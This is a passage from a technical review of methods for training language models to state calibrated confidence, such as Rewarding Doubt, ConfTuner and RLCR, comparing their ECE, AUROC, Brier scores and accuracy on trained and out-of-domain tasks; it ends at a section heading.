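The safest way to reward calibration is to reward only the stated confidence, not the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, answer trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. In a separate step, the model saw its own answer and stated a confidence from 0 to 10. The training rewarded only this number, using a log score with limits at both ends. Because the answer was already fixed, the model could not raise its reward by answering badly, and the log score needed no bonus for right answers.

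Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more. After training, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.35 to 0.02, and AUROC, the measure of discrimination, rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, though training could have changed it because the same weights produce the answers and the confidence. Calibration gains were uneven on other models.

| Model | ECE before and after | AUROC before and after |
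|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 → 0.03 | 0.68 → 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.32 → 0.09 | 0.56 → 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.36 → 0.13 | 0.58 → 0.89 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.53 → 0.15 | 0.60 → 0.91 |

The smallest Qwen model ended with the best discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the worst calibration. Anyone with a record of its answers could correct the calibration by adjusting its stated confidence levels to match its accuracy. Discrimination improved greatly in all five models, whereas most of the training for people failed to improve it. Trivia may suit this kind of learning, because a model often either has a fact or lacks it.

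The same method worked less well on questions with several right answers, where the model gave a confidence for each item it listed. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08, but AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.69.

Reinforcement learning is not essential for training a single number. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used ordinary supervised training with a proper score. When a model is about to state a percentage, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100. If π_i is the probability of stating i%, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

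Σ π_i (y − i/100)²

This is the Brier score the model would receive on average if it stated its confidence many times, and the training reduces it directly. If the model is equally likely to make each of the four statements in the first table, the loss produces pushes in exactly the proportions shown there. Reinforcement learning has to estimate those pushes from a few samples. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) point out in *Narrow Decision Models* that the same is true for classifiers with known labels, where direct training on a proper score has the same optimum as reinforcement learning but avoids the sampling noise.

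ConfTuner needed only 2,000 examples and four minutes on four GPUs, while each run of Rewarding Doubt took seven days on one GPU. The examples came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages. On new HotpotQA questions, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen result shows that training with a proper loss can leave a model poorly calibrated, even though calibrated confidence minimizes that loss.

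If a model writes out its doubts before stating a confidence, supervised training of the final number doesn't reward the doubts that led to a good number. Reinforcement learning can reward them, because the reward applies to everything the model wrote.

### Training answers and confidence together

Damani and colleagues trained both at once with the combined reward, a method they called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. For each question, the model wrote 32 replies, each with its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence from 0 to 1.

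The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA. Each had eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, which gave the model reason to be uncertain. The test used 1,000 questions with both necessary paragraphs present. The table compares the result with correctness-only training and with several ways of obtaining a confidence estimate from the correctness-only model.

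| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness-only reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| The same, probability of the answer's words | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| The same, separate classifier (log loss) | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| The same, separate classifier (Brier loss) | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
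| The same, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Each classifier was a second copy of the 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict from a question and its written solution whether the solution was right. The linear probe was much simpler and computed a weighted sum of the correctness-only model's activations at the end of its reply. The model trained with the combined reward matched or beat the classifiers without needing a second model.

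The 0.9-point accuracy difference is smaller than the uncertainty of about 1.5 points in each figure from testing on 1,000 questions. The calibration difference is far too large to be due to chance. After correctness-only training, the model was in effect certain of every answer, since a model that always states a confidence of 1 and gets 63% of answers right has a Brier score of 0.37.

However, the model could have achieved most of the improvement in its Brier score without distinguishing between questions. A model that gets 62.1% of answers right and always states a confidence of 0.621 has a Brier score of 0.235, which would account for most of the drop from 0.37 to the trained model's 0.21. The trained model did learn to separate right answers from wrong ones, but only moderately well, with AUROC rising from 0.50 to 0.69. Its stated confidence covered the whole range but was mainly between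 0.4 and 0.8.

The model's confidence scores were also fairly consistent. When the researchers had it repeat its analysis of the same answer, its confidence usually changed little. When they collected different answers to the same HotpotQA question, only one of which could be right, its confidence scores for them added up to about 1.

For other models, a general correction can explain even more of the gain. The ECE of OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 0.38 under the correctness-only reward to 0.09 under the combined one. But its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than if it had stated its overall accuracy every time, and its AUROC was only 0.58. Qwen3-8B did worse. Its ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.23, and its Brier score of 0.28 was worse than if it had stated a confidence of 0.62 for every answer.

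Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-8B extensively, and the model got 61% of the test questions right before this training began. It may have been so uniformly confident at the start that its replies contained few lower confidence numbers to reward. That could also explain ConfTuner's poor result on the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, since ConfTuner's loss also barely changes the probability of numbers that the model almost never states. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

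Results in mathematics were similar. Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, and ECE was 0.10 under the combined reward, compared with 0.26 under the correctness-only reward. AUROC under the combined reward was 0.67, well below the classifiers' 0.78. The model's analyses were often generic and didn't refer to particular steps of the solution. Adding a short round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning, on 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, raised AUROC to 0.78.

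### Whether writing about uncertainty helps

This warm-up result suggests that a good analysis can improve the final confidence number. To measure the effect on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained with the combined reward to leave out its analysis, and the model rewarded only for correctness to write one.

| Reward in training | Analysis at test | Words and word-pieces per reply | Accuracy | ECE |
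|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Yes | 249 | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Combined | No | 113 | 61.7% | 0.09 |
| Correctness-only | Yes | 224 | 62.3% | 0.34 |
| Correctness-only | No | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 |

The reward improved calibration far more than the analysis did. Telling an overconfident model to think about its doubts barely helped, much as lengthy instructions about calibration didn't help people. But the comparison doesn't test a model trained without an analysis. The model in the second row had always written one before stating its confidence, so part of its higher error may come from the unfamiliar format.

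### What calibration costs in accuracy

In theory, the combined reward does not favor worse answers, but experiments by other teams have found a loss of accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) of Korea University repeated the training while developing their own method. The table lists their accuracy figures beside those from MIT. Lee and Lee used a harder set of mathematics tests, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

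| Team | Model | Training questions | Correctness-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| MIT | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| MIT | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| MIT | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% |
| Korea University | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Korea University | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% |
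| Korea University | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Korea University | Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% |

Most of these differences are individually small enough to be due to chance. The Korea University mathematics average includes two competition exams of only 30 problems each, so a few problems can shift it noticeably. But all eight differences are in the same direction, and the last is more than seven points. The combined reward therefore probably reduces accuracy, usually by a point or two. All of these models were still more accurate than before training.

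Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a larger trade-off between accuracy and calibration and offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes right answers more common, which raises average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, training for calibration should lower average confidence, so the two goals conflict.

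The proof is valid only if the target for confidence stays fixed, but the target is the model's own accuracy, which rises as right replies become more common. Suppose half the replies to a question are right and have a confidence of 0.95, while the other half are wrong and have a confidence of 0.85. Average confidence is 0.90 and overconfidence is 0.40. If training raises the share of right replies to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.91, but overconfidence falls to 0.31, so the gain in accuracy has improved calibration. In general, swapping a wrong reply for a right one cannot increase overconfidence, because it adds 1 to the count of right replies and at most 1 to the total confidence.

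Another possible explanation is the form of the combined reward. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, while under the correctness-only reward the difference is always 1. The combined reward therefore strengthens the incentive to be right when confidence is above 0.5 and weakens it when confidence is below 0.5. At a confidence of 0.1, a right answer earns only 0.2 more than a wrong one, so a rare success on a hard problem teaches the model little. The best strategy is still to answer as well as possible, but training may approach it more slowly. Dividing by the standard deviation would restore the scale of these rewards but might bring back the bias towards overconfidence. If this explanation is right, the losses should occur mostly on hard problems.

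Whatever the cause, Ma and colleagues have a reasonable remedy. The model writes its reasoning and answer, and then its confidence. Their method trains both parts at the same time, but applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the confidence.

They also reduce the noise in the calibration reward. If the model answers a question 16 times and is right 12 times, the procedure trains its confidence partly towards 0.75 and partly towards 1 or 0, depending on whether the individual reply was right. The group's share of right answers has a variance 16 times smaller than that of a single result. But the share is the same for every reply to a question, so a model that learned only from it would give its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

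On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B trained with this method matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and outperformed training with the combined reward by 4.3%. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.44 before training to 0.13.

An experiment by Damani and colleagues seems to count against training for correctness and calibrated confidence separately. They took a model trained only for correctness and trained it further, rewarding only its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was fairly low at 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance and far below the 0.69 from training for both goals together. They suggest that the two goals may reinforce each other, or that a model trained only for correctness is a poor starting point.

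The poor starting point seems the better explanation, because Rewarding Doubt also trained only the confidence and reached an AUROC of 0.86, but with models that had not just been through training that made them certain of everything. Ma and colleagues avoid this stage by training the confidence from the beginning. Separating the rewards therefore seems the better choice where accuracy matters most, although the direct comparison so far comes from the team that proposed it.

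### Adding confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. Lee and Lee therefore have the model state its confidence in its answer (a) and, separately, in its reasoning (r). They subtract a further penalty from the combined reward, which is a multiple of (a − r)² when the answer is right and a multiple of r² when it is wrong.

This recovered much of the lost accuracy. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B reached 56.5%, Qwen3-8B 66.1% and the distilled Llama model 56.7%. ECE also improved on the combined reward, from 0.22 to 0.18 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.16 to 0.15 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.29 to 0.25 for the Llama model.

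The reward is no longer proper, however. If both multiples are λ and the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest at

a = p / (1 + λp(1 − p)) and r = pa

With λ = 1, an answer that is right half the time gets the highest expected reward at a stated confidence of 0.4. The penalty thus encourages models to understate their confidence in general, which helps a model that is still overconfident but would harm one that is not. It doesn't encourage giving up, because the best expected reward, pa, rises with p. General understatement can't explain the whole improvement, because Qwen3-8B also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with its AUROC rising from 0.76 to 0.83.

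### Thresholds and single steps

Some users only need to know whether an answer is reliable enough for their purpose. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried training a model directly on this decision. They used Kalai and colleagues' open rubric, which states the penalty in the question, and varied the threshold randomly across training questions.

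Training with constantly changing thresholds failed on Qwen3-4B. The model refused about as often at a low threshold as at a high one, and it refused too much even when wrong answers carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noise from the changing thresholds. Damani and colleagues had little success with a fixed threshold either. They gave half a point for "I don't know", but when the model later had to answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE was still 0.31. Such a reward only teaches a model to tell whether its confidence is above or below one half.

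Wu and colleagues then had the model state its confidence and used a program to apply the threshold afterwards. They rescaled the marks and averaged them over all thresholds, which gave exactly the combined reward, as the mixture of exams in the second section does.

The measure of success was the ratio of right to wrong answers among those the model chose to give. On a hard mathematics test, withholding low-confidence answers multiplied the small model's ratio by about 2.2 compared with answering everything (a gain of 0.81 on a logarithmic scale). For OpenAI's GPT-5, a much larger model, the ratio was multiplied by about 1.2 (a gain of 0.21). Each gain compares a model with itself, so the small model's larger gain doesn't mean that it gave better answers than GPT-5.

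They also extended the method to the individual steps of a solution. The user sees the whole solution with the doubtful steps highlighted, because deleting them would make it incoherent. The individual steps in the training solutions weren't labeled as right or wrong, so the model learned only from whether the final answer was right. The improvement in the ratio was much smaller, at 0.18 on the same scale, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's was only 0.02. The final answer is weak evidence about any one step, since a solution can contain nine correct steps and fail on the tenth.

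### Several answers at once

A doctor with incomplete information may want a list of possible diagnoses. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. The reward was the number of right answers minus the average of the three Brier scores. When only one answer could be right, the three confidences could total at most 1.

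On a set of medical cases, the three answers included 0.77 correct diagnoses on average. A model trained with the combined reward to give one answer averaged 0.65 over three attempts, partly because it often repeated itself. But the three-answer model's first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The calibration term probably didn't cause this drop, since a model trained to give three answers without any reward for calibration scored about the same, at 42%.

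On programming tasks, the same training raised the average number of working programs from 0.89 to 1.38 out of three, and the share of first programs that worked from 27% to 48%. Replies were also less than half as long in total. Asking for several answers can therefore lower or raise the accuracy of the first one, depending on the task.

### Whether training creates self-knowledge

A model that states well-judged confidence after training may have learned something new about its own abilities, or it may have learned only to report a signal already present in its output. The table gives the AUROC on the trained task for four sources of confidence. The first three use the same correctness-only model, and the separate reader is a classifier trained on examples of that model's right and wrong answers.

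| Team, model and task | Stated confidence | Probability of the answer's words | Separate reader | Model trained with the combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| MIT, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Korea University, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Korea University, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

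In every row, the correctness-only model's output contained a signal at least as good as the confidence that the combined reward produced, although the model didn't state it. On HotpotQA, for example, the probabilities of the answer's words were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, but they ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than the combined-reward model's stated confidence did. This favours the view that training mostly teaches a model to report a signal that was already readable in its output.

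Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model's internal state reflects whether a statement is true, and suggest that their training lets the model use that information. On TriviaQA, a probe of the unmodified model's internal state reached an AUROC of 0.82 and an ECE of 0.02. The trained model had a higher AUROC of 0.86, but the probe was tested on a different set of answers, of which 59% were correct, compared with 63% for the trained model. The gap is therefore weak evidence that training added anything.

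The written analysis doesn't seem to add much information either. Damani and colleagues trained some classifiers on solutions alone and others on solutions with an analysis of the uncertainty. Small classifiers did better with the analysis, but those with 7 billion parameters did equally well without it, since a capable classifier could detect the reasons for doubt in the solution itself.

Self-knowledge in a stricter sense would mean that a model can judge its own answers better than an equally capable outsider that has seen the same number of examples. The classifiers at MIT are close to such outsiders, because they began as copies of the same base model, and they show no clear disadvantage. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to rate answers by OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On HotpotQA, the Llama model's ECE was 0.11, against 0.26 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence,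 and its AUROC was 0.72 against 0.70. The comparison favored the Llama model, because GPT-4o had received no such training. But the Llama model had no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so judging answers this well doesn't require private knowledge of how they were produced.

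## Whether a model's trained calibration carries over to other tasks

A small model trained with a proper scoring rule can state accurate confidence on the kind of question it was trained on, but its users will ask about other things. Researchers therefore test such models on out-of-domain questions, which come from datasets not used in training. Trained models are usually much better calibrated on these questions than untrained ones. However, a model could achieve most of that improvement just by no longer claiming certainty, without getting better at judging whether any particular answer is correct.

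### From HotpotQA to six other datasets

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with the combined reward and then tested it on six other datasets. SimpleQA and TriviaQA test recall of facts, and the facts in SimpleQA are obscure. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain math problems, and those in GSM8K are at grade-school level. GPQA and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice tests of expert science and everyday knowledge, respectively.

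The accuracy and AUROC columns describe the model trained with the combined reward. The "always 0.5" column gives the expected calibration error (ECE) that a model with the same accuracy would have if it stated a confidence of 0.5 for every answer.

| Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE, untrained | ECE, correctness-only reward | ECE, combined reward | ECE, always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
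| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Average | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The model trained with the Brier score had an average ECE of 0.21 on other tasks, less than half that of the correctness-only model but seven times the 0.03 it achieved on HotpotQA. A version trained with the log score also averaged 0.21.

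Average accuracy was 56.2% after training with the combined reward, compared with 53.9% after correctness-only training and 53.3% before any training. Nearly all of the advantage over correctness-only training came from the two mathematics sets. On MATH-500, correctness-only training on HotpotQA lowered accuracy from 46.8% to 38.6%, while the combined reward lowered it only to 45.4%.

The remaining calibration error was mostly underconfidence on CommonsenseQA and mostly overconfidence on SimpleQA. Only 9% of the CommonsenseQA answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of the 0.30 error. On SimpleQA only 12% were right, so at least 0.22 of the 0.34 error was overconfidence. If all the error on each dataset was in its main direction, the model's average confidence was about 0.46 on SimpleQA and 0.61 on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right. Its confidence rose with accuracy,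 but far too little, much like the hard–easy effect in people.

### Looking calibrated by coincidence

On CommonsenseQA, the combined reward seems to have made calibration worse. The combined-reward model's ECE was 0.30, against 0.00 for the untrained model and 0.09 for the correctness-only model. Damani and colleagues explain that the correctness-only model states 85–100% confidence on every dataset, and all the models happen to get about 90% of CommonsenseQA right. A model that stated 90% confidence on every question would have an ECE of about 0.01 there and 0.78 on SimpleQA. The combined-reward model's confidence was still better at separating right answers from wrong ones on CommonsenseQA, with an AUROC of 0.73, while the correctness-only model's was 0.50, which is chance level.

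The same coincidence can make a calibrated model look better than it is. Always reporting 0.5 confidence shows no self-knowledge either, but it would have given an average ECE of 0.23 on these six datasets, barely worse than the trained model's 0.21. It would have beaten the trained model on GPQA and MATH-500, where accuracy happens to be near 50%. To support a claim of transfer, a trained model should therefore at least beat this constant.

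The Brier score allows a fairer comparison, because always stating 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the accuracy. The trained model did better, averaging 0.21, so its confidence carried some information on new tasks, though only a modest amount. A model that always stated its true accuracy on each dataset, such as 0.121 for every SimpleQA answer, would have averaged 0.17. Someone who had marked enough answers from each new dataset to know the accuracy could therefore have done better by using that figure instead of the model's stated confidence.

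### Eight training runs against the constant

The table shows this comparison for eight training runs with the combined reward, four by the MIT team and four by Lee and Lee at Korea University. It leaves out two MIT variants, one with the log score (Brier score of 0.22 on new tasks) and one with a supervised warm-up (0.24). Each figure is an average over five or six datasets from outside the training domain. The teams used somewhat different datasets, so the fairest comparisons are within a row or with 0.25.

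| Team and model | Trained on | Accuracy, correctness-only | Accuracy, combined | Brier score, correctness-only | Brier score, combined | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| MIT, OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 50.8% | 49.3% | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| MIT, Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 65.5% | 65.6% | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| MIT, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
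| Korea University, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 39.5% | 43.6% | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Korea University, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 47.6% | 46.0% | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Korea University, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 47.2% | 51.0% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Korea University, Llama-8B, distilled | Mathematics | 40.5% | 42.1% | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

On unfamiliar tasks, the combined reward led to much better Brier scores than correctness-only training in all eight runs. However, only the three MIT models trained on HotpotQA beat 0.25, the score a model would get by always stating a confidence of 0.5. The other five did worse than that. The combined reward seems to reduce accuracy slightly on practised tasks, but it did not do so consistently on new ones, where accuracy was higher than after correctness-only training in five runs and lower in three.

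Although both runs trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, the MIT model's AUROC averages 0.67 on the five test datasets they share, and the Korea University model's averages 0.57. The Korea University model also had a lower AUROC on HotpotQA itself, at 0.57 against 0.69. Lee and Lee sampled eight replies per question in training instead of 32, which may be part of the reason. Whatever the cause, training with this reward does not guarantee good discrimination on new tasks.

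Lee and Lee's own reward, which adds a stated confidence in the reasoning, did somewhat better. Its Brier scores on the same four runs were 0.25, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.25, so only the Qwen3-8B version clearly beat the constant. Its average ECE was 0.16 to 0.19, compared with 0.20 to 0.28 for the combined reward.

### A warm-up that damaged the answers

In the MIT experiments, calibration transferred worst after training on mathematics, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25 on five other datasets. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would have produced an ECE of about 0.20. The error was 0.10 on TriviaQA and GPQA but 0.54 on SimpleQA, where the model still rated its answers about obscure facts as probably correct.

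The variant that began with a warm-up, supervised training on 500 written analyses, had a lower ECE, 0.18, and a higher AUROC, 0.66. But it got only 43.8% of the new questions right, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up. Damani and colleagues read its replies and found that it often reached the correct answer in its reasoning but then gave an unrelated number as its final answer, apparently because answers in its training had always been numbers. They had at first suspected that the warm-up had made the model lose knowledge.

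They added one line to the prompt, telling the model not to give arbitrary numbers when the question had nothing to do with mathematics. Accuracy rose to 49.8%, which recovered most of the loss. But ECE rose to 0.21 and AUROC fell to 0.62, so correcting the formatting fault also removed some of the variant's apparent advantage in confidence. A drop in accuracy on new tasks can therefore come from how a model formats its answers, and reading the replies helps distinguish this from lost knowledge.

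### Training only the confidence

Rewarding Doubt and ConfTuner, which train the stated confidence and not the answer, show the same split between calibration and discrimination. In Rewarding Doubt, Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on trivia and tested it on CommonsenseQA and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In ConfTuner, Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA (questions with unstated reasoning steps) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The ConfTuner rows are averages over those four datasets.

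| Method, model and test | ECE before training | ECE after training | ECE, always 0.5 | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama-3-8B, MedQA | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Rewarding Doubt, Llama-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.54 → 0.64 |
| ConfTuner, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
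| ConfTuner, Ministral-8B | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

Only ConfTuner's Llama model had a lower ECE than the constant. The constant is unfairly hard to beat on MedQA because the model happened to get 52% of the questions right, and neither paper gives the Brier scores needed to settle the comparison. But a constant always has an AUROC of 0.5, and discrimination improved in every row. Bani-Harouni and colleagues make a similar point about CommonsenseQA, where ECE did not improve but AUROC did.

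Rewarding Doubt improved discrimination less on new tasks than on the trivia task used in training. AUROC rose by 0.27 on trivia, but by 0.16 on MedQA and 0.10 on CommonsenseQA. ConfTuner's results varied by model. The Ministral model gained more on HotpotQA (0.27) than on the new datasets (0.13 on average), while the Llama and Qwen models gained more on the new datasets (0.09 and 0.08) than on HotpotQA (0.05 and 0.03). Some individual datasets showed little or no improvement. The Ministral model's AUROC on StrategyQA stayed at 0.51, and the Llama model's on TruthfulQA rose only from 0.54 to 0.57. TruthfulQA tests for popular misconceptions, and a model that has learned one may have no signal that its answer is wrong.

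Calibration also depended on the training questions. When Li and colleagues trained the Llama model on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model and 0.04 after training on HotpotQA.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also took a model trained to rate its confidence in one answer per question and had it rate each item in a list, on questions with several right answers. Its ECE was 0.18, compared with 0.53 for the untrained model and about 0.1 for a model trained on lists. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.66.

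### Shuffling the confidence numbers

Lee and Lee ran a control that helps separate a general drop in confidence from better judgment of individual answers. They took the confidence numbers their trained Qwen2.5-7B had stated and shuffled them among its answers. This kept the overall spread of confidence the same but broke the link between each number and the answer it was stated for.

| Confidence on out-of-domain questions | ECE | Brier score |
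|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only reward | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lee and Lee's reward, shuffled | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Lee and Lee's reward, as stated | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The paper correctly concludes that a flatter spread of confidence cannot explain the whole improvement in ECE, but it explains about nine-tenths of it, since 0.31 of the 0.34 improvement remained after shuffling. This model's AUROC on new tasks was only 0.54, which means its confidence was barely related to whether its answers were correct, so shuffling had little effect. Shuffling would do more harm to Qwen3-8B, which reached an AUROC of 0.69 with the same reward.

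The results by dataset also suggest a general drop in confidence. Lee and Lee's method had a lower ECE than the combined reward on five of the six new datasets, including SimpleQA (0.43 versus 0.51). The exception was StrategyQA, where the model got 74% right and ECE rose from 0.09 to 0.19. Lower confidence on every dataset would produce this pattern, as it did in the analysts whose training made them more cautious on every task.

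### Confidence in rival answers

If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidence in all the different answers it might give should add up to at most 1. Damani and colleagues tested this by sampling many replies to each question. They averaged the confidence attached to each distinct answer and added up the averages. In symbols, if the model gives K distinct answers with average confidences q₁ to q_K, then a consistent model has

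q₁ + q₂ + … + q_K ≤ 1

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Peru several times, and it sometimes answers "Lima" with 0.7 confidence, sometimes "Cusco" with 0.5 and sometimes "Arequipa" with 0.4. Only one of these can be right, so the confidences should add up to at most 1. They add up to 1.6, so the model must be overconfident in at least one answer. This test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, which makes it useful on new tasks, where the answers may not have been graded.

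The combined-reward model's confidence in contradictory answers to the same question added up to about 1 on HotpotQA. On datasets from outside the training, its totals exceeded 1, though they stayed much closer to 1 than the correctness-only model's did. The combined-reward model therefore remained overconfident on some unfamiliar questions and could give high confidence to answers that contradict each other.

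Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model can pass with poor confidence estimates. A model that always states a confidence of 0.1 will pass unless it gives more than ten different answers, and a model that repeats the same wrong answer with full confidence will always pass.

### Why any of it carries over

Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the transfer they observed: the model reasons in writing about its uncertainty, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves during training, and it uses the same internal representations to solve a problem and to assess the solution. None of their experiments isolates all three, but there is some evidence on each.

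Writing an analysis of its doubts helps a model on new tasks but is not essential. When the trained model was told to skip the analysis, its ECE on the six new datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Its Brier score also rose to 0.26, so it no longer beat a constant confidence of 0.5. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write an analysis lowered its ECE just from 0.46 to 0.39. Rewarding Doubt and ConfTuner trained models to state a numerical confidence after the answer without such an analysis, and discrimination still improved on new tasks.

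Rewarding Doubt and ConfTuner also suggest that calibration can carry over to new tasks without a training target that changes as the model learns. Rewarding Doubt left accuracy on its training task almost unchanged, and ConfTuner learned from a single answer to each of 2,000 questions. Tan and colleagues cite findings that reinforcement learning generally carries over to new data better than supervised training does, but ConfTuner's supervised training improved discrimination on new tasks about as much as Rewarding Doubt's reinforcement learning did. However, when Damani and colleagues trained a model first for correctness and then for confidence, it reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on new tasks, compared with 0.68 when they trained for both together. The first model's poor starting point may explain its lower score.

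The argument for shared representations is based on how well separate classifiers evaluate a model's answers. These classifiers do well on familiar questions and poorly on new ones.

| Team, model and training | Separate classifier, AUROC on practised and new tasks | Combined reward, AUROC on practised and new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.66 → 0.58 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| MIT, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.78 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.60 |
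| Korea University, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.72 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Korea University, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.83 → 0.57 | 0.76 → 0.66 |

The classifier was better on the practised task in three of the four rows, but worse on the new tasks in all four. This is the best argument for training a model to state its own confidence, even where a separate classifier is better on the practised task. However, the classifiers were given solutions from the correctness-only model, which contain no discussion of doubts, and this may explain part of the difference.

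Two of Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that sharing matters less than the table implies. In one, their trained Llama model rated GPT-4o's answers. On the four new datasets, its ratings had an average ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.14 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, and an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.57. In the other, they left the Llama model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its internal state. The classifier's AUROC on the new datasets was 0.60 when it started from random values and 0.64 when it started from the values the model uses to choose its words, close to ConfTuner's 0.66. Most of what carried over was therefore already present in the Llama model's internal state before this training.

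### Other wordings and larger models

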